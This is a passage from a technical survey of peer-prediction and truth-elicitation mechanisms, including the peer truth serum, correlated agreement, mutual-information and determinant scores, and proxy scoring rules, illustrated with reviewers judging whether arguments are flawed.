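Moving a forecast up or down makes sense only when there are two possible answers. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extended the method to small groups with more than two answers, and analysed which restrictions such a mechanism has to place on respondents' beliefs when the designer doesn't know the prior. In *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (2014), they proposed a mechanism that needs no extra assumptions about how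 respondents update their beliefs and can handle continuous measurements if the prior is smooth enough. Witkowski and Parkes note that each added answer makes it harder for respondents to predict the whole distribution, which is a practical obstacle to all such extensions.

### The peer truth serum

Boi Faltings, Radu Jurca and Goran Radanovic did away with the predictions. In their *Peer Truth Serum*, a respondent gives only an answer, and the designer pays for agreement with a peer at a rate that depends on how common the answer usually is:

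payment = C / R(answer) if the peer gives the same answer, and 0 otherwise,

where C is a positive constant and R is a public distribution of answers. The designer may add any amount that depends only on the peer's report, since this doesn't affect what the respondent should say.

Suppose C is 1 and R is 0.2 for "flaw" and 0.8 for "no flaw", the true shares across such arguments. A match on "flaw" then pays 5 and a match on "no flaw" pays 1.25. A reviewer who saw a flaw expects 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for reporting it and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 for denying it. A reviewer who saw none expects 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06 for reporting none and 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 for inventing one. Someone who hasn't read the argument expects exactly 1 from either answer. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic call this property arbitrage-free. The designer can subtract C from every payment so that uninformed respondents earn nothing on average.

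Reading raises the expected payment from 1 to 1.25, so the designer has to multiply the payments by 40 to cover an effort of $10. A match on "flaw" then pays $200, and a match on "no flaw" pays $50. These are also the cheapest non-negative payments for a designer who knows every probability in the example, but here the designer needs only R.

The reviewer expects a higher reward for honesty because finding a flaw doubles their estimate that a peer will report one, from 0.2 to 0.4, while their estimate for "no flaw" falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6. In general, honesty requires that observing an answer raise the probability of that answer by a larger factor than that of any other. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic call such beliefs self-predicting. With two answers, this condition holds whenever respondents' signals are positively correlated. With more answers it can fail, because seeing one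 answer could raise the probability of a similar, rarer answer by a larger factor.

Unlike the methods of Prelec and of Miller and colleagues, this method lets two respondents draw different conclusions from the same signal. For example, one reviewer may trust its own reading more than another does. Respondents only need to start from the same prior and update in the right direction.

The public distribution has to be roughly right. For the reviewers, honesty pays best as long as R("flaw") lies between 0.15 and 0.40, the two beliefs a reviewer can have about a peer. Suppose a designer with no data sets R("flaw") to 0.5 at the start. Matching on "flaw" then pays the same as matching on "no flaw", so everyone reports "no flaw", as they would with a flat payment for agreement. These false reports lower R("flaw"), and once it falls below 0.40 the reviewers have reason to be honest again. Faltings,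 Jurca and Radanovic call such reports "helpful" because they bring the public distribution closer to the truth. That description is reasonable when the aim is to estimate a distribution, such as the quality of a product over many customers, but it is less apt when somebody wants to know whether a particular argument is flawed, because the reports contain no information about that argument.

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic prove that no payment rule that asks only for an answer can make honesty a strict equilibrium for every prior. Two people with different priors can see different things and end up with the same beliefs. Any such rule then gives them the same incentives, so they will report the same answer, and one of them will be lying. Faltings and his colleagues also prove that their own rule is the only arbitrage-free one that is truthful when R is close to the common prior and still steers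 R towards the true distribution when it isn't, provided that respondents' beliefs are closer to the truth than R is.

Goel describes how to estimate R when there are many similar questions. If people report pollution levels at many places, the designer can pay a person for matching a peer at the same place and use reports from comparable places to estimate how common each level is. For reviewers, R would be the share of "flaw" reports on other arguments of the same kind. Dishonest past reports would distort R, and reviewers who agreed to always give the same answer could collect the payment without reading the arguments.

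The peer truth serum has had some practical trials. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers who have seen ten tasks with an answer of 100 tend to overestimate an eleventh whose answer is 50. Faltings and colleagues found that a bonus for uncommon answers, derived from the serum, eliminated this bias. They also ran a public forecasting site, Swissnoise, which randomly assigned users to a conventional prediction market or to the peer truth serum, and found about the same accuracy in both. The second result is encouraging because only the market paid users according to what actually happened.

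### Tests on people

It is hard to test whether the Bayesian truth serum makes people more honest when their true answers are unknown. John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in 2012 to measure questionable research practices, and Weaver and Prelec count that study among the encouraging early results. But surveys like this have no record of misconduct to check the answers against. If the payments lead more researchers to admit to questionable practices, the extra admissions may well be honest, but nobody can confirm that from the survey alone.

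Weaver and Prelec avoided this difficulty by asking people which names and terms they recognised, and inventing a third of the items. In their first experiment, 133 people in a laboratory gave an answer and a prediction for each of 72 items. Some participants were told that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top-scoring third would receive $25 each. For the others, a lottery decided which third received the $25. Half of each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

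The second experiment, with 117 students online, used 60 items and tied the money directly to the scores. After each item, participants in the truth-serum groups saw what either answer would have earned, at $1.50 per point of information score. The bonus for claiming recognition was now 25 cents. The percentages of items that participants claimed to recognise were:

| Group | Real items, first experiment | Invented items, first experiment | Real items, second experiment | Invented items, second experiment |
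|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Bonus for claiming recognition | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The serum reduced false claims by much more than it reduced claims about real items, so people weren't simply saying "no" more often. It also worked when participants earned a bonus for claiming to recognise items, although Weaver and Prelec had set the amounts so that honesty would pay better. In the first experiment, a participant who had both incentives and claimed to recognise everything would have gained about $4 in bonuses but risked losing a one-in-three chance of $25.

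The participants' own answers determined the scores, which generally punished false claims. In the group with the serum alone, claiming to recognise an invented item scored −0.99 on average in the first experiment, compared with 0.34 for denying it. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had only the bonus, false claims scored 0.23 and honest denials 0.08. Exaggeration was more common in that group than its members had predicted. The serum penalised lying only among people who were mostly honest, as expected of a rule that guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium.

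Participants may have been honest because the instructions told them that honesty paid and that an MIT professor had invented the method. Some evidence suggests that the payments themselves had an effect. In the second experiment, the rate of false claims among people with both incentives fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. In a third experiment, 27 people saw the payments without any explanation or request for honesty. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, but by the last quarter of the survey they made no more false claims than people who had received the explanation. This group was small, and Weaver and Prelec had taken its payments from the second experiment. The result therefore shows that people can learn from such payments, but it doesn't test whether honesty would emerge in a group whose own answers determined the scores.

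A fourth experiment compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups received a bonus of 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Of the 70 participants, those under oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, and those with the serum 21%. In the fifth, participants voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the serum to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%. An earlier study by Barrage and Lee had found that the serum reduced this kind of exaggeration but did not eliminate it, and Weaver and Prelec could not explain the difference.

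In the second experiment, the payments made little difference to how many participants claimed to know three of the invented items. With the serum, 54% still claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* and 36% the film *School for Dogs*, about as many as without it. No other invented item reached 20%. Weaver and Prelec think that many participants really believed they knew these three, because they resemble the word "interjection" and the titles of real films. If so, those participants were honest but mistaken, and paying them for honesty would not have changed their answers.

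### From honest answers to correct ones

A separate method uses the same data to decide which answer is correct. Prelec, Seung and McCoy published it in *Nature* in 2017 as "A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem". Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer whose actual share of responses most exceeds the group's average prediction of that share. The rule assumes that respondents are honest and pays them nothing, whereas the truth serum gives each of them a reason to be honest. According to Goel, the surprisingly popular rule can select more correct answers from a crowd.

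The rule can overturn a majority. Suppose the reviewers were less skilled and saw a flaw in only 40% of flawed arguments, while still wrongly seeing one in 10% of sound arguments. A majority vote would then call nearly every argument sound. A reviewer who saw a flaw would predict that 25% of the group would report one, and a reviewer who saw none would predict about 14%. For a flawed argument, the actual share would be 40%, above the average prediction of about 19%, so the rule would correctly choose "flaw". For a sound argument, the actual share would be 10%, below the average prediction of about 15%, so the rule would choose "no flaw".

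This works in any large group of such reviewers, because each one predicts a weighted average of the two possible shares, 40% and 10%. The actual share is therefore above every prediction if the argument is flawed and below them all if it is sound. A minority that has found a flaw can win because the reviewers who missed it still allow for that possibility in their predictions.

However, honest reports are not enough to identify the correct answer. Suppose the original reviewers read a sound argument with an unusual but harmless step, which 60% of them mistake for a flaw. None of them expects a step like this, so they predict 40% or 15% as before. Their average prediction is 30%, and the rule selects "flaw", as it would for a flawed argument. The truth serum score for "flaw" is also 0.798 in both cases. Because the reports and predictions are identical, neither calculation can show whether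 most reviewers found a real flaw or made the same mistake.

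## Scoring agents across many questions

Agreement between two reviewers means little until we know how often they would agree by chance. In Miller and colleagues' method, the designer calculates this rate from a known prior, and in the Bayesian truth serum the respondents forecast it. If the same reviewers read many similar arguments, the designer can count how often one reviewer's report on one argument matches another reviewer's report on a different argument. These reports can match only by chance, so the count shows how much agreement to expect from reviewers who haven't read anything. The reviewers only have to report "flaw" or "no flaw" and don't need to make forecasts.

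### Agreement minus chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed this for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image is offensive or a student's solution is correct. The simplest version needs two reviewers and three arguments. Both reviewers report on argument A, the first also reports on B, and the second also reports on C. Each receives

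payment for A = 1 if their two reports on A match, minus 1 if the first reviewer's report on B matches the second's report on C.

The reviewers must not know which arguments the designer will use for the reward and which for the penalty.

Two honest reviewers match on the shared argument with probability 0.08 + 0.68 = 0.76. Their reports on different arguments match with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so each scores 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 on average. If both always report "no flaw", they always match on both the shared and the different arguments, so each scores 0. A reviewer who always reports "no flaw" when paired with an honest peer also averages 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, as does one who tosses a coin.

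A reviewer should report even a rare finding, because honest reporting has a higher expected score. Suppose the designer uses every report once for a reward and once for a penalty. The expected score for reporting a flaw is the probability that the peer reports a flaw in the same argument, minus the probability (0.2) that the peer reports one in some other argument. A reviewer who has seen a flaw puts the first probability at 0.4, so they expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for reporting it and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for denying it. A reviewer who has seen none expects 0.05 for saying so and −0.05 for inventing one.

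The reviewer therefore expects a higher payment for reporting a flaw whenever the chance that the peer saw one is above 0.2, the overall frequency of "flaw" reports. The threshold was 0.5 with a flat payment for agreement and 0.262 with the logarithmic payments, which the designer had to calculate from the prior. The overall frequency is an average of the reviewer's two possible beliefs about the peer (0.4 and 0.15), so it always lies between them. The threshold rises or falls as flawed arguments become more or less common.

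Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives reviewers a higher reward. Reviewers may differ in skill, as long as each is right more than half the time when they try. The proof also requires the designer to assign arguments so that each report counts towards penalties as often as towards rewards, and so that reviewers cannot guess on which arguments they will face a less accurate peer. If they could guess, they could save their effort on those arguments.

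To cover $10 of effort, the designer has to multiply the payments by 125. An honest reviewer then gains $125 on about 24% of shared arguments, owes $125 on about 16%, and breaks even on the rest. Adding $125 to every payment prevents debts but raises the average to $135, compared with $50 under the peer truth serum. The expected payment before multiplying is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.1)², where 0.2 and 0.8 are the shares of flawed and sound arguments, so it shrinks as flaws become rarer. If only one argument in a hundred were flawed, it would fall to about 0.005, and the multiplier would have to rise to about 2,000. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that the expected payment goes to zero as nearly all the answers become the same, so the designer needs a lower limit on how often the rarer answer occurs.

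Answering without reading pays nothing but is still an equilibrium, because a reviewer whose peers don't read can't earn anything by reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted reviewers who always read and report honestly are enough to remove this equilibrium, even if the designer doesn't know who they are. However, the payments would have to be large. If one peer in a hundred is such a reviewer and the others never read, reading an argument earns 0.0008 on average, so the multiplier has to be 12,500 to make it worth $10.

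### Correlated agreement

Paying for exact matches can fail when there are more than two answers. Suppose reviewers must also say whether a flaw is a gap in the argument or an outright error. The two labels are equally common, and two reviewers who both see a flaw give it the same label 60% of the time. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse such cases with a matrix that they call Delta. Each entry is the frequency with which two signals occur together on one question, minus the product of their separate frequencies:

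Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) P(j).

A positive entry means that the two signals occur together more often than by chance. For the three answers, the matrix is:

| | Peer saw a gap | Peer saw an error | Peer saw no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a gap | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.020 |
| Saw an error | 0.006 | 0.014 | −0.020 |
| Saw no flaw | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0.040 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments, two honest reviewers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.068. If both call every flaw an error, they earn 0.08, because they no longer lose anything when one sees a gap and the other sees an error.

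Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement mechanism removes this temptation by counting two reports as a match whenever their entry in the matrix is positive. The designer still subtracts the score that the same rule gives to reports on different questions. "Gap" and "error" now match, and honest reviewers earn 0.08. The designer needs to know which entries are positive but not how large they are. With only "flaw" and "no flaw", the entries are 0.04 on the diagonal and −0.04 elsewhere, so the mechanism is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's and honest reviewers again earn 0.08.

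The proof starts from the fact that, when both agents are honest, the expected payment is the sum of all the positive entries in the matrix. Any other pair of strategies only changes which entries are counted, and no selection of entries can add up to more than all the positive ones. An agent that gives the same answer whatever it sees has an expected payment of zero, because that payment is a sum of whole columns and each column adds up to zero.

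Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. A mechanism is informed-truthful if no pair of strategies has a higher expected payment than joint honesty, and every pair in which at least one agent ignores its signal has a strictly lower one. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and making no effort earns less. But other strategies that use the signal may earn exactly as much as honesty. In the example, reviewers who call every flaw an error also earn 0.08, so the payment gives them no incentive either to mislabel flaws or to label them correctly.

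A stronger property, strong truthfulness, allows a tie with honest reporting only if both agents relabel the answers in the same way. No table of scores can achieve it for this example, even if the designer knows every probability. To stop one reviewer from swapping "gap" and "error", an exact match has to score higher than a match between the two. But then both reviewers can call every flaw an error, which turns all their partial matches into exact ones and scores higher than honest reporting. Shnayder and colleagues prove this for every matrix with the same pattern as the one above.

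This difficulty is common in real grading. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from a large online-course platform, covering 104 questions. Paying for exact matches is strongly truthful only if one student's grade makes every different grade from a peer less likely. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with four or five, because a 2 from one student also makes a neighbouring grade from a peer more likely. Correlated agreement was strongly truthful, apart from certain relabellings, for roughly half of the questions. These figures assume that the students graded honestly.

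If the designer doesn't know which entries are positive, they can estimate the signs from the reports by splitting the questions into two halves and using the estimates from each half to score the other. Agents wouldn't gain by distorting the estimates, because the true signs combined with honest reports give the highest possible payment. Sampling error can still give a dishonest strategy some advantage. With n possible answers, the number of questions needed to keep that advantage below ε is proportional to at most n³/ε², so going from two answers to five multiplies the bound by about 16.

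### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why such payments work. They propose to pay each agent the mutual information between its report and a peer's, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In Claude Shannon's standard version, this is

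I(X; Y) = the sum over all pairs of answers of P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

Mutual information is zero if the reports are independent. For the two reviewers it is 0.08 ln(0.08 / 0.04) + 2 × 0.12 ln(0.12 / 0.16) + 0.68 ln(0.68 / 0.64) = 0.0276 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The uncertainty about one reviewer's report is 0.500 nats, so knowing the other reviewer's report reduces that uncertainty by less than 6%.

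The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that nobody can increase mutual information by altering one of the two variables without further knowledge of the other. Let X be what a reviewer saw, X̂ what the reviewer reports and Y the peer's report. We can break down the information that X and X̂ together contain about Y in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X̂; Y | X) = I(X̂; Y) + I(X; Y | X̂).

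The reviewer produced X̂ from X alone, so once X is known, X̂ adds nothing about Y and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X̂; Y) is at most I(X; Y). Lying, guessing, merging answers and adding noise are all ways of processing the signal, so none of them can raise the payment. For example, a reviewer who hides half of the flaws they see reduces the mutual information with an honest peer from 0.0276 to 0.0119 nats.

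The argument doesn't require the peer to be honest, because the inequality holds for any Y. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning no other strategy scores higher, whatever the other agents do. Other strategies may still tie with it. Reporting the opposite of every signal preserves all the information, which is why relabelling equilibria remain.

Kong and Schoenebeck show that several older mechanisms fit this account. Under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic payments, an honest reviewer averages −0.473. A designer who forecast the peer's report from the prior alone would score −0.500, and the difference, 0.0276, is the mutual information. Correlated agreement uses a different measure, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Delta matrix. The sum is 0.16 for the two reviewers, and the mechanism pays honest agents half that amount. The data processing inequality also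 holds for this measure and for a family of others that Kong and Schoenebeck build from convex functions.

Calculating the payment is harder, because mutual information is a property of the joint distribution of reports and the designer sees only a sample. Kong and Schoenebeck admit that there is some "wishful thinking" in their scheme for this reason, and assume a large number of questions. No fixed number of questions is enough to make the expected payment exactly equal the mutual information. With T questions, the expected value of any payment is a polynomial in the joint probabilities, and as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) points out, Shannon's formula is not a polynomial. The error can be large. Two reviewers who judged 20 arguments by tossing coins would appear to share about 0.027 nats of information on average, nearly as much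 as honest readers really do. Free-text reports don't form a table of answers to count, so later methods estimate the mutual information with a language model.

### The determinant score

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure of information that a designer can estimate without bias from a few questions. It is the absolute value of the determinant of the table of joint frequencies. For the two reviewers, the determinant is

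0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04.

If the reports were independent, one row of the table would be a multiple of the other, and the determinant would be zero.

The score rewards honesty because the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. Suppose a reviewer reports "flaw" with probability a after seeing one and b after seeing none. As a matrix, this strategy has rows (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b), and its determinant is a − b. The table of reports is the table of signals multiplied by both reviewers' strategy matrices, so its determinant is

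(a − b) × (a′ − b′) × 0.04,

where a′ and b′ describe the peer. A reviewer controls only the first factor. Its absolute value is 1 for honesty (a = 1, b = 0) and for reporting the exact opposite, and smaller for everything else. A reviewer who always gives the same answer has a = b, which makes the whole product zero. The same reasoning works for any number of answers, since a square matrix of probabilities whose rows add up to 1 never has a determinant larger than 1 in absolute value, and reaches 1 only if it merely relabels the answers.

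The table compares the three measures when the peer is honest:

| What the reviewer does | Agreement minus chance agreement | Mutual information (nats) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.08 | 0.0276 | 0.04 |
| Hides half of the flaws they see | 0.04 | 0.0119 | 0.02 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reports the opposite | −0.08 | 0.0276 | −0.04 |

To calculate the payment, the designer divides the shared questions into two groups, counts how often each pair of answers occurs in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. The expected payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant, so it is never negative. If the peer always reports the opposite of what they saw, an honest reviewer loses money under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments and would earn more by lying too. Under the determinant score, the honest reviewer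 earns the same as they would with an honest peer.

A few questions are enough because the determinant of a two-by-two table only involves products of two probabilities, and two separate questions give an unbiased estimate of such a product. With C possible answers, each group needs at least C questions, so the reviewers must share at least 2C questions, which is four when the answers are "flaw" and "no flaw". Kong proves that honesty is then a dominant strategy. If at least one peer with correlated signals is honest, honesty is also strictly better than any other strategy except relabelling the answers. The designer doesn't have to know anything about the prior.

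With only four arguments, though, the payment depends mostly on luck. In the example, the product of the two determinants is 1 with probability 0.013, −1 with probability 0.006, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.0064, so the multiplier must be 6,250 to cover $40 of effort on the four arguments. An honest reviewer would get nothing 98% of the time and would otherwise gain or owe $6,250. Kong's main analysis also leaves out the cost of effort. She notes that no mechanism can make effort worthwhile when nobody else makes an effort.

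*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) extends the idea to any measure of mutual information that satisfies the data processing inequality and is a polynomial in the joint probabilities. Each such measure leads to a dominantly truthful payment with a finite number of questions. Designers can therefore choose other scores, including some with better incentives for effort. Researchers have since tried the determinant score on language models.

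### What the questions must have in common

All these mechanisms assume the questions are independent draws from the same distribution, so that agents cannot tell them apart before working on them. Under this assumption, the agents no longer need a common prior. Kong lets each agent hold its own beliefs about how often the answers occur, as long as it believes the questions are alike.

A designer can easily violate this assumption by accident. Suppose half of the arguments come from a careless source and are flawed 35% of the time, while the other half come from a careful source and are flawed 5% of the time. The overall share of flawed arguments is still 20%, and two honest reviewers still earn 0.08 per argument under correlated agreement. But a reviewer who looks only at the source, and reports a flaw in every argument from the careless one, earns 0.075 per argument when paired with an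 honest peer. Reading the arguments adds only 0.005, so the multiplier needed to cover $10 of effort rises from 125 to 2,000. The designer could prevent this by scoring each source separately, but only after noticing that the sources differ.

Kong's determinant score also assumes that agents use the same strategy on every question. Shnayder and colleagues show that correlated agreement doesn't need this assumption if the designer presents the questions in random order, because varying the strategy then has the same expected payment as using the average strategy throughout. Their argument requires a payment that is linear in the joint frequencies, which the determinant score is not.

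Side information about a peer is as much of a problem here as under the earlier rules, because the data processing inequality doesn't cover it. Under correlated agreement, the reviewer who knows that three in ten peers will mistake a sound step for a flaw expects a score of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for reporting a flaw and −0.1 for truthfully reporting none.

Agents may also base their reports on a feature that is easier to agree on than the one they were asked about. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by their length. If two reviewers report a flaw in the longest fifth of the arguments and in no others, they always agree, and each earns 0.32 per argument without reading, four times as much as for reporting honestly. Correlated agreement rules out such schemes only if the intended signal has a larger sum of positive entries in its Delta matrix than any alternative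 signal. That is unlikely when the intended signal is as noisy as these reviewers' judgement and the alternative is as easy to observe as length.

### Scores as a measure of quality

A designer may want to use the scores to identify the good reviewers. Kong proves that the determinant score can do this on average. If at least three agents have informative reports, and the reports are independent given the correct answer, the difference between two agents' expected scores is proportional to the difference in the quality of their reports. Quality is measured by the same determinant, computed against the correct answer. A reviewer who caught 90% of flaws instead of 60%, with the same rate of false alarms, would have an expected score 2.56 times as high from the same peers.

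Actual scores can be far from their expected values. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) used simulated graders and real peer-grading data to test how fairly payments reflect the quality of each agent's reports. Most mechanisms did poorly as originally proposed. The ones that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting, and theoretical guarantees of honesty only roughly predicted how well a mechanism resisted it in practice. This trade-off is awkward for anyone training or selecting AI systems, because a reward has to both measure quality and resist strategic reporting.

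### What the designer can ask for

In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) ask when a multi-question mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium. Their main result covers mechanisms that pay for each of an agent's reports separately, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's does. Any such payment rule divides the agent's possible beliefs about a peer's answer into regions with straight boundaries, according to which report has the highest expected payment. With two possible answers, the boundary is a single threshold. Honesty is strictly best if each signal leads the agent to a belief inside the region for that signal. They prove that a suitable mechanism exists exactly when the designer can draw such regions for every possible frequency of the peers' answers, using parameters that vary linearly with those frequencies. Dasgupta and Ghosh's threshold is the frequency of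 "flaw" reports, and it meets this condition whenever two reviewers' signals are positively correlated.

Zheng and colleagues give a necessary condition for mechanisms of any kind. If the designer knows the joint distribution of the reports, but the labels are missing from one agent's answers, the designer must be able to restore them. For the two reviewers, this is easy if the designer knows that their signals are positively correlated, because the answer that tends to accompany the peer's "flaw" must be "flaw". Without that knowledge, the designer cannot restore the labels, however much data is available. The determinant score assumes nothing about the correlation, so it cannot distinguish honesty from a consistent reversal of the answers.

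Zheng and colleagues also consider designers who want to know an agent's belief about the correct answer. Suppose two agents have signals that are independent given the truth, the designer is uncertain about the distribution, and the mechanism pays for each report separately. Then the designer cannot ask for only part of the belief. For example, if an argument may be sound, incomplete or wrong, a reviewer has to state a probability for each of the three, even if the designer only wants the probability that it is wrong.

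## Scoring probability forecasts against a proxy for the truth

A reviewer who reports "flaw" may be nearly certain or barely persuaded, so a probability is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the argument. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they can only be applied when the correct answer is known. Two groups of researchers have replaced the correct answer with a noisy proxy, often derived from other agents' reports.

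### Unbiased proxies

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, wanted to score forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. An intelligence agency that hires analysts for their forecasting skill, for example, can't wait years to see whether the candidates were right. A forecaster who reports the probability q receives

score = 1 − (q − t)²,

where t is the proxy, a number between 0 and 1. This is the Brier score with the proxy in place of the outcome. If the forecaster expects the proxy to be m on average, its expected score is

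1 − (q − m)² − the variance of t.

The forecaster can't influence the variance, so its best report is q = m. Honesty is therefore the best strategy exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the probability the forecaster gives to the event. Single values of the proxy can still be far from that probability. The ordinary Brier score is the special case where the proxy is the outcome itself. The outcome is unbiased because, for an event with probability 0.6, it is 1 six times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6.

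The logarithmic rule also works with an unbiased proxy if the designer writes it as t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q), because only the average of t then affects the expected score. A rule that penalizes the absolute distance between q and t instead rewards the forecaster for reporting the proxy's median, so it needs a proxy whose median equals the probability of the event. If the proxy is the outcome itself and the forecaster believes the event has probability 0.6, the median is 1, which is why the linear payment described at the start made such a forecaster report 1.

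### A proxy made from other forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues build their proxy from the forecasts themselves. They take the average forecast a and move it away from 0.5:

t = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²).

They explain the adjustment with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. Two forecasters each flip it once in private, and one who sees heads gives the next flip a 0.68 chance of heads. If both report 0.68, both saw heads, and the two flips together justify a forecast of about 0.76. The average of their reports is too cautious because each forecaster has seen only one of the two flips.

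This proxy would be badly biased for the reviewers who look for a flaw in an argument. If a large group reports honestly, those who saw a flaw report 0.6 and the others 0.1, so the average is 0.40 for a flawed argument and 0.15 for a sound one. A reviewer who has seen a flaw expects the average to be 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30, so if the plain average is the proxy, its best report is 0.30 instead of 0.6. If the others adjust their reports in the same way, the average moves closer to 0.2, and repeated adjustments end with everyone reporting 0.2 whatever they saw. Moving the average away from 0.5 makes the bias worse, because both averages are below 0.5 and would fall to 0.31 and 0.03. The best report after seeing a flaw would then be 0.20.

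Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any such proxy will be slightly biased, but think that forecasters are unlikely to know the bias. They tested proxy scoring on data from the third year of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, with 98 questions and 426 forecasters. For 210 pairs of people who had answered at least 60 questions in common, they compared how well different scores identified the better forecaster. They estimate that, with 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on the real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, presumably because each outcome is either 0 or 1, so scores based on only a few outcomes depend heavily on luck. They left the effect of proxy scoring on forecasters' incentives to future work.

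### Correcting for known errors

The average forecast in the example is biased, but in a predictable way, and a designer who knew the bias could remove it. Liu and colleagues do this for a reference that says either "flaw" or "no flaw", such as the verdict of one other reviewer. Let e₀ be the probability of a false alarm, in which the reference says "flaw" about a sound argument. Let e₁ be the probability that it misses a flaw. Take any strictly proper scoring rule, and write S₁ for the score of the forecast if the argument is flawed and S₀ for its score if the argument is sound. The forecaster receives

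R("flaw") = [(1 − e₀) S₁ − e₁ S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R("no flaw") = [(1 − e₁) S₀ − e₀ S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

If the argument is flawed, the reference says "flaw" with probability 1 − e₁, so the expected payment is

(1 − e₁) R("flaw") + e₁ R("no flaw") = [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] S₁ / (1 − e₀ − e₁) = S₁.

The two terms in S₀ cancel, and the square bracket equals 1 − e₀ − e₁. If the argument is sound, the terms in S₁ cancel in the same way, and e₀ R("flaw") + (1 − e₀) R("no flaw") = S₀. So whether the argument is flawed or sound, the forecaster receives on average the score it would have received against the truth.

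Suppose a reviewer forecasts 0.6, and the designer uses the Brier rule as a negative loss. The true score is −(1 − 0.6)² = −0.16 if the argument is flawed and −0.6² = −0.36 if it is sound. A peer's verdict has e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.4, so the denominator is 0.5. The corrected scores are

R("flaw") = (0.9 × −0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) / 0.5 = 0

R("no flaw") = (0.6 × −0.36 + 0.1 × 0.16) / 0.5 = −0.40.

The corrected scores average to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × −0.40 = −0.16 for a flawed argument and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × −0.40 = −0.36 for a sound one. Without the correction, a reviewer who put the probability of a flaw at 0.6 would do best to report 0.4, the probability that the peer says "flaw".

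The correction amounts to building an unbiased proxy. Set z to 1 if the reference says "flaw" and to 0 if not, and let

t = (z − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

The corrected score equals t S₁ + (1 − t) S₀. In the example, t is 1.8 after "flaw" and −0.2 after "no flaw", and its average is 1 for flawed arguments and 0 for sound ones.

The corrected score is noisier than the true score. For a reviewer who puts the probability of a flaw at 0.6, its variance is four times as large, so the designer needs four times as many questions to measure the reviewer's accuracy equally well. The variance grows as 1 / (1 − e₀ − e₁)². If peers missed 85% of flaws instead of 40%, the denominator in the score would be 0.05, and the same forecast would score 3.24 when the reference is "flaw" and −0.76 when it is "no flaw". When e₀ + e₁ = 1, the reference is "flaw" equally often for flawed and sound arguments, so it contains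 no information and the formula divides by zero.

### Estimating the error rates

Nobody knows a peer's error rates when nobody can check the answers. Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often several agents agree. Let p be the share of flawed arguments, and suppose that agents' errors are independent given the truth. The probabilities that one, two and three randomly chosen peers all say "flaw" about an argument are

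one peer: p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

two peers: p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²

three peers: p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³.

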